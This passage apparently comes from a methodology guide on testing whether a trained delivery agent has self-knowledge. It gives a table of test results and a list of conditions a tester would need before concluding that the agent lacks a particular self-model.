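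| What its body is like | 10%, then 1% | "We found no sign that the agent can take account of a changed trailer length in a new task. Its training gave it no reason to learn this." |
| How well it does on each type of parcel | 30%, then 89% | "The agent's choices reflect its success rate on each type of parcel." |
| Whether it remembers this parcel | 30%, then 4% | "The agent did not use the state of its memory to decide which parcels to deliver." |
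| What process it is running in | 50%, then 50% | "The test was inconclusive, because the agent also failed the control task." |

The 96 per cent figures are only as reliable as the reference agents. If the tester overlooked a shortcut and the true false-pass rate is 10 per cent, they fall to 93 per cent. The first two rows also overlap because the second ability depends on the first in this case, so passing both doesn't provide two separate pieces of evidence for general self-awareness. Summarising the results as "the agent is self-aware" would mislead a reader about the trailer, and "the agent has no self-model" would be false.

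### When to say that a system lacks a self-model

The wording about the trailer stops short of saying that the agent has no model of its body. To say that a restricted system lacks a particular piece of self-knowledge, a tester would need all of the following:

1. The claim names the fact, such as the length of the trailer, and the tasks in which the agent would use it.
2. The agent passes the control tasks but does no better on the real test than the best possible agent without the knowledge.
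3. Reference agents with the same senses, network and amount of training nearly always pass. If the test in the earlier example detected 95 per cent of true cases instead of 60, a failure would leave a probability of under 3 per cent instead of 18.
4. Probes on every part of the agent's memory do no better than on an untrained network. Copying the memory between two episodes that differ only in this fact also never changes what the agent does next.
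5. A little extra training doesn't bring the knowledge out. The tester gives a copy of the agent some practice on a task that rewards it, and gives the same practice to an agent whose earlier training made the knowledge useless. If the first learns much faster, it may have had the knowledge already.

Even then, the claim covers one fact and one version of the network. To certify that an AI has no self-model of any kind, a tester would have to repeat this for every fact about itself that the AI might use, and nobody has a complete list. It is safer to show that the information can't reach the system. An agent that sees a single still picture, with no memory and no record of its last press, can't know at the start of a shift which of four identical carts it drives. Later it might, because it can leave traces in the world, for instance by always steering its cart towards the same wall. The tester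 would have to rule that out too, and an agent that never found out which cart it was driving would deliver very few parcels.
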